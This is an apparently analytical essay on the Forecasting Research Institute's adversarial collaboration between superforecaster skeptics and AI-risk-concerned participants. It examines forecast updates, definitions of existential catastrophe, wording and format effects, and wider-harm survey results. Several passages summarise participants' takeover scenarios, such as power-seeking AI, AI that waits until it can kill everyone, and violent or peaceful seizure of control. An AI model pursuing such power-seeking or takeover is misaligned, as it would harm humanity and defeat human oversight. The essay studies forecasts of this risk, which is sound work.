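| Group | First median | Final median | First range | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The concerned median was 250 times the skeptical median at the start and about 170 times at the end. Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned side, but each median moved by about a fifth of its starting value. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, away from the concerned group.

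In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one person can move it. The same concerned participant ranked sixth at the beginning and at the end, and lowered their forecast from 25% to 20%. If this person had not changed their forecast, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. The skeptics' median rose because one person raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. If each of the six had been equally likely to raise or lower their forecast, independently of the others, all six would have moved in the same direction only one time in 32. But their changes may not have been independent, because they had all lived through the same two months of news. OpenAI had just released its language model GPT-4, and governments and the public were beginning to respond.

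Three of the six gave those responses as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. The participant at the median said relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their first forecast had largely ignored, so this change may be due as much to reflection as to the news. Together these three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's members lowered their forecasts. They had changed their expectations about the world, and none mentioned reading the definition differently.

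One of the other three had learned that the arrival of our species was less disastrous for other human species than they had thought. Another gave no reason. The last credited the forum and the short forecasting exercises, which had drawn attention to ways AI could take over without immediately killing everyone.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one made no change. The remaining skeptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. Some of the other changes came from thinking about the arguments. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a dangerous period when AI systems are gaining control but are not yet clearly superior. Another moved up after a discussion of why AI systems might seek power, then moved down again because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

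Other changes show how imprecise people's estimates of very small probabilities are. One skeptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. Someone who expects to raise a forecast should already have raised it, so this person multiplied theirs by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic". Another skeptic worked through a series of narrower questions and got about a hundredth of the figure they had given directly. The exact ratio between the groups therefore means little, though errors of this kind cannot account for the difference between 0.1% and 25%.

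Small changes of mind are normal in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Most of those projects presumably produced new data on the disputed point. The AI collaboration could produce only arguments and forecasts, so it gave participants less reason to change their minds.

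A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, reports that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates. The 2024 report had described the same kind of movement as mild convergence. The newer wording seems to describe the groups better, since each median depended on one person, although most individuals did change their numbers.

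The abstract differs from the 2024 report in other ways. It describes two studies, while the 2024 report covers one project with 22 participants. It calls the sides "AI experts" and "expert forecasters", although two of the skeptics were domain experts. It places the groups' closer agreement on wider harms at "2500 and beyond", while the 2024 survey questions covered periods ending in 2100, 2200 and 3023.

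### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey at the end of the project, the institute asked everyone for each side's three best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues then grouped the answers. The table shows which of a side's own arguments also appear in its opponents' grouped answers. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue.

| Argument | Who makes it | Did the other side list it? |
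|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theory deserves limited weight without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People can probably solve alignment and keep control | Skeptics | Roughly: people have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm many people | Skeptics | No |
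| 2100 is too soon | Skeptics | No |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past rates are a poor guide to a technology this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing very fast | Concerned | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard, unsolved problem | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and power | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

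Nine of the twelve arguments appear on both lists. Skeptics also gave a reason for concern that concerned participants mentioned much less often, which was that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. Someone whose own forecast is low can easily accept this reason.

Some of the omissions from the concerned group's list are less serious than they look, because individual participants in the group raised points close to the two missing skeptical arguments. They mentioned the delay in bringing AI into the economy and asked what an AI system would gain by killing everyone.

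A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the report noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This omission may matter more, because people who think survival requires many things to go right will tend to forecast a higher risk than people who think we survive unless many things go wrong. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant giving this argument in the survey, so the skeptics may have left it out because they rarely heard it.

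The test was also fairly easy to pass. Each list pools the answers of up to eleven people, so an argument can appear even if most of them never thought of it. Rosenberg and colleagues quote two skeptics for the argument about seeking resources and power, for example. The researchers also did the grouping themselves. A harder test would have mixed the summaries and asked judges to guess which side had written each one. Some participants might have done well on that test. Blake, for example, writing as the other side, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to explain why power-seeking AI should not worry anyone.

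People can also repeat an argument while giving its words a different meaning. Gus and Flint, both skeptics, described the danger in terms of "sentience", though Gus added that one might call it independent agency. The concerned participants described the danger as coming from highly intelligent systems with the wrong goals. A reader who takes "sentient" to mean conscious would think Gus and Flint were waiting for consciousness, which the concerned group's argument does not require. Stella, a concerned participant, said one of the skeptics' best arguments was that the case for AI risk uses vague concepts such as "intelligence". None of the skeptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote on their own best arguments made this complaint, so it was probably not central to their doubts.

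The institute asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether that group understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. In comments, some participants wrote that the other group misunderstood their arguments or relied on factual mistakes.

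In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement, weak participants or misunderstanding explains the gap, but in their conclusion they call the evidence "strong". "Strong" is reasonable for engagement, at least among the skeptics, who put in a median of 80 hours and met the arguments in essays, calls and expert sessions. For misunderstanding, "moderate" is more accurate, because the survey makes it unlikely that either group had missed the other's main points but cannot show that both understood every term the same way.

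### What follows from choosing people who disagree

Scott Alexander had suggested that many superforecasters in the tournament did not know the arguments about AI extinction well enough. In the collaboration, at least nine of them studied those arguments for weeks and kept their forecasts low. But the institute had picked these people partly because they gave good reasons for a low forecast, so they were probably among the best informed to begin with. Superforecasters who had given 0.4% without much thought might have changed their forecasts more. Giving a random sample of superforecasters the same 80 hours of work would be a better test of Alexander's suggestion.

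The study also had no comparison group of people who followed the news for two months without joining the debate. Such a group could have shown how much the concerned participants' forecasts would have fallen without the debate.

Another reader of the institute's summary thought the result counted heavily against the concerned side. This reader wrote that if an argument barely changes the minds of intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long, complicated arguments about the future. The reader added that the skeptics had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in believing that their work matters.

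The point about motives is fair, but the result is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the institute had recruited the skeptics for their low forecasts. Most of the concerned group also stayed well above 1% despite the skeptics' arguments, and several people in that group had good forecasting records too.

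## What happened when participants re-read the definition of catastrophe

At least one participant in the collaboration noticed what the written definition covered only after making a first forecast. Of the 16 people who changed their forecasts, two (one on each side) gave Rosenberg and colleagues reasons about which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe.

### A skeptic reads the definition again

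The skeptic, listed as Participant 18, began at 0.1%. After re-reading the definition, they decided they had focused too much on the requirement that a collapse last a million years. A disaster could also count if it destroyed much of the population or economy and people then slowly died out, even if the last of them lived until 2120 or 2220. The skeptic had left these possibilities out of the first forecast, so they raised it to 0.3%.

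Later, while preparing for a video call, the same skeptic worked out what a world economy of less than $1 trillion would mean. Divided among eight billion people, $1 trillion is $125 a year each, which is too little to live on. The skeptic concluded that at least 85% of the population would have to be dead and the rest almost powerless economically, and cut the forecast to 0.2%.

The definition is stricter than the first re-reading suggests, because the collapse has to pass one of the thresholds before 2100. Suppose an AI-designed virus made everyone infertile in 2090. Humanity would die out by about 2200, but the disaster would not count as a catastrophe, because billions of people would still be alive and working in 2100 and the world economy would probably still be well above $1 trillion.

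Wording was only part of the reason for either change. The skeptic also raised the forecast because of warnings from people who had helped develop AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, and lowered it because separate military AI systems might act as a barrier against a misaligned one. So re-reading the definition moved this forecast by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the two groups' first medians were 24.9 points apart. The change is more substantial as a ratio. If every skeptic had tripled their forecast, the concerned group's first median would have been about 80 times the skeptics' instead of 250 times.

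### A concerned participant moves ten points

Participant 1 had the highest forecast in the study and lowered it from 65% to 55%. This participant had come to take more seriously an AI takeover that does not immediately kill everyone. For example, the AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep people alive so that it could trade with distant aliens. Participant 1 tentatively put 10% on a takeover without extinction, which matches the drop of 10 percentage points in the forecast.

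Participant 1 did not come to see the future as safer. In Anna and Tom's table, 10 percentage points moved from the first row, where AI kills everyone, to the third, where AI takes control and people live on. If the institute had asked for the chance that AI would either take over or kill everyone, Participant 1 could have answered 65% both times. In the scenario about resources, people still die out, but later.

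Participant 1's 10-point change was 50 times as large as the skeptic's largest change, but it did not affect the concerned group's median, because Participant 1 had the highest forecast in the group both before and after. It does affect how we should interpret the group's movement toward the skeptics, because members lowered their forecasts by a total of 55 points, and nearly a fifth of that came from Participant 1 reclassifying an outcome.

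Other people might distinguish more sharply between extinction and other disasters. One reader of the published study, who otherwise largely shared the concerned group's views, considered extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If all the concerned participants had mistakenly forecast extremely bad outcomes instead of catastrophe as defined, and correcting this divided their numbers by five, their initial median would fall from 25% to 5%. If the skeptics also tripled their median to 0.3%, the concerned median would still be about 17 times as high. Both corrections are far larger than the participants' own explanations justify, since only one person on each side reported anything similar.

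### Arguments about extinction, and a question about collapse

Others may have misread the question without noticing. Ike, a skeptic, argued that about three quarters of people in Papua New Guinea live off the land in rural areas, so more than seven million people would remain even if nobody else survived. Claire, another skeptic, mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of almost 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Survivors in either place would prevent human extinction, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe as the institute defined it. Seven million subsistence farmers would produce far less than $1 trillion a year, and 10,000 people is far below the population threshold of a million. Either outcome would count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors did not recover within a million years.

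The skeptics may have carried this way of thinking over from the tournament, where 10,000 survivors really would have been enough to avoid extinction.

In a video call, Blake, a skeptic, said that a virus could kill 99.9% of people and leave a few alive for another 20 years or so without coming close to meeting the definition. That scenario would meet the definition if the collapse began before 2100 and the survivors then died out. Wesley, a concerned participant, pointed out that the economic threshold might cover hunter-gatherers in Papua New Guinea even if more than a million of them survived. Blake replied that they would have to stay that way for a million years, and seemed to accept that this might happen. Yet in the final survey, Wesley summarized the skeptics' case by writing that a few survivors would keep the question from resolving yes. Wesley clearly knew the definition better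 than that, so some of this is probably loose language.

The confusion may also have had little effect on the forecasts. A skeptic who forgot that the definition includes permanent collapse can repair the argument by adding that the survivors would recover. If 10,000 people increased by 1% a year, they would pass a million in about 460 years, a very short time compared with a million years. A skeptic who expects such a recovery can give almost the same forecast for existential catastrophe as for extinction, so re-reading the definition would barely change their forecast.

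### When AI kills most people but not everyone

In a second question, with a much looser threshold, the institute asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. More than three billion people could survive such a disaster, and civilization could recover completely.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
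|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% | 250 | 24.9 |
| Existential catastrophe, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the groups as closer on this question than on existential catastrophe. The ratio between the groups' forecasts was smaller, but the gap in percentage points was larger. The tournament showed the same pattern when its threshold changed from extinction to the death of 10% of humanity.

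The skeptics think a partial disaster is much more likely than a permanent one, but they also think AI is very unlikely to kill even most people. Their median forecast rose from the existential catastrophe question to the 60% question, where a few survivors make no difference, but only to 1%. If the two sides had agreed about how likely AI was to kill most people, and had disagreed only about whether a small remnant would survive, the skeptics' median should have risen to somewhere near 32%.

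The disagreement can be roughly divided into how likely mass death is and how likely it is to become permanent. The concerned group put mass death at 32% and the skeptics put it at 1%, a 32-fold difference. The concerned group's 20% for existential catastrophe is about 63% of its figure for mass death, while the skeptics' 0.12% is 12% of theirs, so the concerned group thought mass death was about five times as likely to become permanent. Multiplied together, these differences give the 170-fold gap. This is only an approximation, because medians don't combine exactly and a slow extinction could count as an existential catastrophe without 60% of people dying in any five years. But if it is roughly right, more of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill billions of people than about whether the catastrophe would be permanent.

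The smaller part was also substantive. Pascal, a concerned participant, noticed that the concerned side thought AI was about as likely to kill 99.9% of humanity as 60%, while skeptics thought killing 60% was about ten times as likely as killing 99.9%. Pascal asked whether the difference came from beliefs about what AI would be able to do or about what it would want.

Skeptics gave both reasons. Ike thought that an all-out nuclear war with today's weapons would probably kill 60% of people but not 99.99%, and that an AI system powerful enough to kill most of us would have little reason to fear the rest. Gus imagined a war that ended when people surrendered after terrible losses. Hank thought 60% deaths were four to five times as likely as extinction, and mentioned a genetic change to a major crop such as rice that goes wrong and causes a famine. Dean did not fit Pascal's pattern. He forecast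 a 2.1% chance that 60% of people would die and a 1.5% chance that almost everyone would.

Riley, on the concerned side, argued that an AI system willing to kill 60% of humanity by itself would probably not care about sparing the rest. It might want their energy and raw materials, see them as a threat, or kill them as a side effect of building things. Pascal added that a system capable of killing 60% would be clever enough to wait until it could be sure of killing everyone. Kim, a skeptic, disagreed, arguing that the more powerful an AI system is, the less it needs to get rid of people.

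Wesley tried the same test on Blake during their call. Blake had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1%, so Wesley asked about the chance of a terrible disaster that fell far short of extinction, suggesting 10% or 50%. Blake said 1.5%. Wesley concluded that most of their disagreement was about how soon AI would be able to kill people, rather than how hard people are to kill. Blake thought it was a mix of the two.

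### Definitions that count lost potential

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both count the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. The table applies three definitions to four imagined futures.

| What AI does before 2100 | Collaboration's existential catastrophe | More than 60% of people die in five years | Permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
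| Kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kills all but seven million farmers within a year, and they never rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kills 70% of people within a year, and the others rebuild in 300 years | No | Yes | No |
| Takes control forever, while billions of people live on | No | No | Probably |

Tom counts the future in the last row as doom, but Anna does not. Under a definition based on potential, Participant 1 might have had no reason to lower their estimate from 65% to 55%.

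The word "probably" is needed because "potential", like "doom", involves a value judgment, and people may disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule would waste that potential. The institute's thresholds for population and output avoid this problem because they exclude that future.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad, and that a better one might make the forecasts more useful. They seem to mean a survey question about when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Some participants said they would not necessarily mind this. A reader asked whether it would include people relying on AI advisers who really served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into AIs. Tom, who worries about AI taking control, would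 presumably want to exclude at least the advisers, so a forecast of takeover in this sense would not be a forecast of the missing row in his idea of doom.

### The same event in percentages and in odds

The same person can also give different answers about the same event, depending on the format of the question. Anna might say 5% if asked for a percentage and "1 in 10,000" if asked for odds. A better definition of doom would not remove this effect, because Anna means the same thing by "doom" both times.

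The institute found a very large effect, possibly of the same kind, when it surveyed the public. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

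The institute introduced the examples and the odds at the same time, so the examples may have mattered as much as the odds. Someone who has just read about a very rare event may conclude that extinction should be even rarer. Either way, most of these people probably had no settled estimate, and the form of the question helped them come up with one.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, an institute employee suggested that the participants would be less susceptible to this effect, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that even a much weaker effect could be enormous. This commenter gave the example of odds reducing the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The medians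 for extinction from AI would then become 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the eightfold gap between the groups would disappear.

Those factors are invented for illustration. A format effect that divided both sides' forecasts by the same number would leave the ratio between them unchanged. To explain the disagreement, it would have to lower the higher forecasts by a much larger factor than the lower ones.

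Skeptics' comments on their own forecasts in the collaboration suggest that percentages may have had the opposite effect. Participant 16, a skeptic, gave a direct forecast of 0.2%, but their answers to a series of narrower questions implied a probability about a hundredth as large. The questions came from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the case for AI catastrophe into steps. Participant 16 said they had been deliberately cautious in the direct forecast, partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and partly to avoid using too many digits. If other skeptics rounded up for similar reasons, the format made the two groups look closer than they were, at least in the ratio between their forecasts.

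Participant 16 did not fully trust the lower number either, and settled on 0.1%. Breaking a forecast into steps can make it too low, because small errors multiply. For example, six steps at 60% each give less than 5%, but if each step should have been 80%, the right answer was 26%. The difference in wording may also have contributed, since Participant 16 thought the final outcome in Carlsmith's questions was worded slightly differently, though with the same intention.

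Very small percentages are also easy to get wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues list the lowest first forecast in the study as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. But the participant described it as one in ten million and said they had meant to type one in a million. One in ten million is 0.0000001 as a decimal, so somebody probably added a percent sign without converting the number. A mistake like this changes the ratio between two forecasts a hundredfold but barely changes the gap in percentage points.

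Mistakes with zeros are a much less likely explanation for forecasts of 20% or 30%. The public's 5% also looked ordinary before it collapsed, so the concerned group's forecasts could be unreliable too. But the concerned participants had spent weeks defending their forecasts in writing, and an effect large enough to explain the difference between 20% and 0.1% would have to have persisted throughout.

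### How wording changes forecasts of AI progress

Surveys of AI researchers provide another test, though they are mostly about when AI will reach certain abilities rather than how dangerous it will be. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can outdo human workers at every task, and another was about AI outperforming people at all jobs. According to a later review of such surveys in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent. Yet the median researcher expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 45 years and of AI outperforming people at all jobs in 120.

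This gap seems to come from how researchers interpreted the questions, because both asked when an event would happen but described it differently. A researcher who reads "every task" may think of separate problems that a machine could solve in a laboratory, while one who reads "all jobs" may think of nurses, judges and priests. Two researchers who answered different questions could therefore appear to disagree by 75 years while expecting the same future.

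The survey also tested whether the format of a question affected the answers. Some researchers gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The answers should be consistent across formats, since someone who sees a 50% chance of an event within 40 years should see at least a 50% chance within 50. But the two formats produced different answers on every forecasting question in the survey. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they averaged the results.

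*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third survey in the series, which took place in 2023 and kept this design. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, saw only one form, and the other half saw only the other. The team fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three pairs of years and probabilities.

The form of a question can affect whether people seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares some researchers' answers from 2016 with their answers from 2019. Among 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, forecasts of high-level machine intelligence had shifted by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). Forecasts from 27 people who gave years for fixed probabilities showed no sign of a shift (p = 0.86). With so few people, the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

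Sometimes a change of wording makes little difference. The same paper compares how good or bad researchers expected the effects on society to be after reading a definition of either "high-level" or "human-level" machine intelligence. The average rating was 0.63 for "human-level" and 0.48 for "high-level". With 373 people, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), though the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect.

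These surveys show that wording alone can produce a gap of 75 years, but only between people who answered different questions. In the collaboration, both sides answered the same question in the same format, so wording could explain their disagreement only if the skeptics and the concerned participants reacted to it very differently. The institute could have tested this by giving half of each group another definition or asking them for odds. But with 11 people on each side, it would have been comparing groups of five and six, and could have detected only a very large effect.

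## Where the groups came closer: wider harms and a thousand years

One participant in the collaboration suggested asking about a wider range of futures than existential catastrophe, so the institute surveyed both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues report the answers in an appendix. The main question lists eleven possible outcomes by 2100, worded so that only one can come true. The list therefore works much like Chalmers's method of elimination.

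### Extinction, misery and a very happy world

The table shows the medians for eight of the eleven futures. It leaves out "other" and the futures in which nobody develops powerful AI or hardly anyone uses it.

| What happens by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
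| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| The population falls by more than half because of AI, but humanity survives | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |

The institute measured well-being by the median country's score in the World Happiness Report's surveys, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7, and the highest was Finland, at about 7.8. The last row therefore describes a world in which the median country is happier than any country was then.

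The groups disagree most about AI that kills everyone intentionally. Rosenberg and colleagues report a ratio of 800 between the medians, which means the skeptics' median of 0.02% was 0.015% before rounding. The ratio is 300 for unintended extinction. One of the survey's examples is profit-maximizing AI systems that release so much carbon dioxide that most of the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The ratio is 18 for extinction that people deliberately cause using AI, so the groups disagree much less about what malicious people might do with AI than about what AI might do by itself.

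The two groups' forecasts of extinction differ far more than they would if the dispute were only about definitions. Their forecasts are much closer for worlds in which people survive but live badly, and the skeptics gave the higher numbers for these. They put 4% on people using AI to make life miserable, for example by building a global surveillance state, while the concerned group put 2% on it.

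The concerned group was also much more hopeful about the best outcome. In the last four rows, powerful AI is in wide use and most people are alive. The concerned group gave about 75% of its probability in those rows to very high well-being, and the skeptics gave about 30% of theirs. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned participants expect AI to turn out terrible or great, while the skeptics expect lower well-being even if humanity survives. That is right, but the lower well-being the skeptics expect is mostly ordinary, since more than half of their probability in these rows is on a score between 4 and 8, a range that includes today's world.

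These are medians of very small groups. The well-being figures come from only ten skeptics, because the institute found a mistake in its wording after one person had answered and discarded those answers. A list like this can also inflate forecasts, since people who are unsure tend to assign some probability to every item. That doesn't seem to have affected the skeptics' forecasts of extinction. Their three medians add up to about 0.06%, half of their final forecast of existential catastrophe, which also covers permanent collapse.

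### Where life under AI rule fits

The survey has no separate row for the third outcome in Anna and Tom's table, in which AI takes control and most people survive. That outcome could fall into any of the four well-being rows, depending on how people feel about their lives. A contented population under permanent AI rule would be in the same row as a flourishing democracy, so Tom could not have expressed his main worry in this survey either.

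Some people think this future makes up most of the danger, including Ryan Greenblatt, the reader who considered extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes. In the comments on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary of the study, he estimated that the study's definition of existential catastrophe covers only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse, since AI systems in charge would probably make it grow enormously, and he expected them to keep some people alive.

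In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, they win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. The violent takeover would count as a bad outcome in the survey if it killed more than half of humanity or left the survivors miserable, but the peaceful one might well count as the best outcome on the list. Greenblatt accepts that people could disagree about how bad a peaceful takeover would be, and forecasts cannot reveal that kind of disagreement about values.

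One of the researchers replied to Greenblatt that they had wanted a wider definition, closer to Toby Ord's, but could not find satisfactory rules for deciding whether humanity was in an unrecoverable dystopia or had lost its long-term potential. Their advisers on the concerned side thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk, so skeptics did not impose the narrow definition on them.

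A wider definition does not necessarily bring two sides closer together, and the narrow one used here may have hidden some disagreement. If the median concerned participant shared Greenblatt's view, their 20% forecast would be a quarter of the probability they put on existential catastrophe in his sense, which would be 80%. The skeptics would probably have raised their forecasts by far fewer percentage points, since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. This is speculative, because most concerned participants seem to have expected a takeover to kill nearly everyone.

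### From 208 to 1.6

The institute also asked for the chance that any of the bad outcomes in the first six rows of the table would happen before 2100, between 2100 and 2200, or between 2200 and 3023. The groups' answers to these questions look much closer.

Odds are the best way to compare forecasts that range from a fraction of a percent to 40%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The concerned group's 20% forecast of existential catastrophe becomes 20/80, or 0.25, and the skeptics' 0.12% becomes about 0.0012, so the concerned group's odds were 208 times the skeptics'. With small probabilities, this is almost the same as dividing one forecast by the other. With larger ones, the simple ratio depends on whether the forecasts are for the event happening or not happening. Forecasts of 40% and 30% that it will happen differ by a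 factor of 1.33, but the equivalent forecasts that it won't, 60% and 70%, differ by a factor of 1.17. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.6 either way.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio of odds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 | 31 |
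| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 | 27.4 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 | 10 |

Karger's explanation is that both groups are worried about AI but disagree about when the danger will come. The gap in percentage points supports this, since it is larger for the six bad outcomes by 2100 than for existential catastrophe and shrinks only when the period is extended to a thousand years. Measured in odds, however, most of the narrowing comes from adding milder harms, which reduces the ratio between the groups' odds from 208 to 6.5. Extending the period then reduces it to 1.6. By that measure, the groups came closer mainly because the question included outcomes that the skeptics consider much more likely than extinction.

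Rosenberg and colleagues describe 35% and 7.6% as within the same order of magnitude, which is true but a generous standard for agreement. Someone who thinks AI has about a one in three chance of doing terrible damage this century has a very different view from someone who thinks the chance is about one in thirteen.

### Adding a coin toss

Widening an event tends to bring forecasts together even when nobody has changed their mind or misunderstood a word, so the last row is not evidence that the two groups had agreed all along and only looked far apart because of a definition. Suppose the institute had asked for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 or that a tossed coin lands heads. The median skeptic would have said 50.06% and the median concerned participant 60%. The gap would be 10 percentage points and the ratio of odds 1.5, almost exactly what the survey found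 for the six bad outcomes over a thousand years, but the two would still disagree about AI as much as before.

The harms in the survey are more relevant than a coin, because it is useful to know that the skeptics see a considerable chance that AI will someday make life terrible for someone. But agreement on the total doesn't show that the two sides expect the same things.

The two groups' totals consist of very different outcomes. If we sum the medians for 2100, extinction makes up 15.5 of the concerned group's 23.5 percentage points of bad outcomes, or about two thirds. For the skeptics, it makes up 0.06 of about 7.6 points, which is less than 1%. Most of the rest of the skeptics' total is very low well-being.

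### Why the medians do not add up

These shares are approximate, because the medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the median of a total. The concerned group's six medians sum to 23.5%, but its median was 35% when the institute asked directly about any of the six. As a share of the direct answers, existential catastrophe is about 57% for the concerned group and 1.6% for the skeptics, so the groups still differ widely.

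The problem is more serious for the thousand-year figures. The skeptics' medians for the three periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%, which add up to 39.6%. Yet their median probability that none of the bad outcomes would happen within a thousand years was 70%, which leaves only a 30% chance of at least one. An example with three invented skeptics shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake.

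| | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First skeptic | 8% | 12% | 2% | 78% |
| Second skeptic | 8% | 2% | 20% | 70% |
| Third skeptic | 1% | 12% | 20% | 67% |
| Median | 8% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 110% because a different person is the outlier in each period.

Adding up each group's medians for the three periods gives 39.6% for the skeptics and 39% for the concerned group, which makes the skeptics look very slightly more worried. The better figure for the skeptics is 30%, which is 100% minus their median for "never". If each skeptic's answers add up to 100%, this is the true median of their totals, whereas 39.6% need not be any skeptic's total or the median of those totals.

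### The same total at different times

In the survey, the concerned group put 35% on a bad outcome before 2100, 3% on the next century and 1% on the eight centuries after that. They apparently think that if humanity gets through this century safely, it will have more or less solved the problem. The skeptics put most of their probability of a bad outcome after 2100.

If none of the six bad outcomes has happened by 2100, then, judging by the medians, the skeptics would see about a 24% chance of one over the rest of the thousand years, and the concerned group about 8%. The groups reach similar totals partly because the skeptics see a lower risk than the concerned group before 2100 and a higher risk afterward.

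The skeptics spread their probability over the thousand years more evenly than the concerned group did, as Rosenberg and colleagues write, but their forecasts are still not very even. Their 12% covers one century and their 20% covers more than eight, so they too seem to think the risk per century will be much lower after 2200.

The survey did not break down the later periods by outcome, so the skeptics may have given extinction far more weight in those forecasts than in their forecast for 2100. James, a skeptic, told Stella, a concerned participant, that their own view of existential risk from AI would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because a superhuman AI would take a long time to be built, become misaligned and kill everyone. If most skeptics think like James, the disagreement over severity is partly a disagreement over dates. If they mainly expect centuries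 of bad government aided by AI, the groups disagree about severity at every date.

It is also unclear how seriously to take a forecast for 3023. Someone making the same kind of forecast in 1023 would have had to predict the world of 2023. Many participants stressed that they were not confident about the distant future, and someone with no idea what will happen after 2200 might answer 20% because it seems neither too high nor too low. The institute asked everyone to assume that nothing except AI causes extinction, which is a much larger assumption over a thousand years than over 77.

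### Skeptics who say they are worried

The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" may themselves cause verbal disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues write that many skeptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. One described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another put the other group's name, "risk-concerned", in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned too. A newspaper reader who hears that superforecasters are skeptical of AI risk may miss this and assume they think AI is safe.

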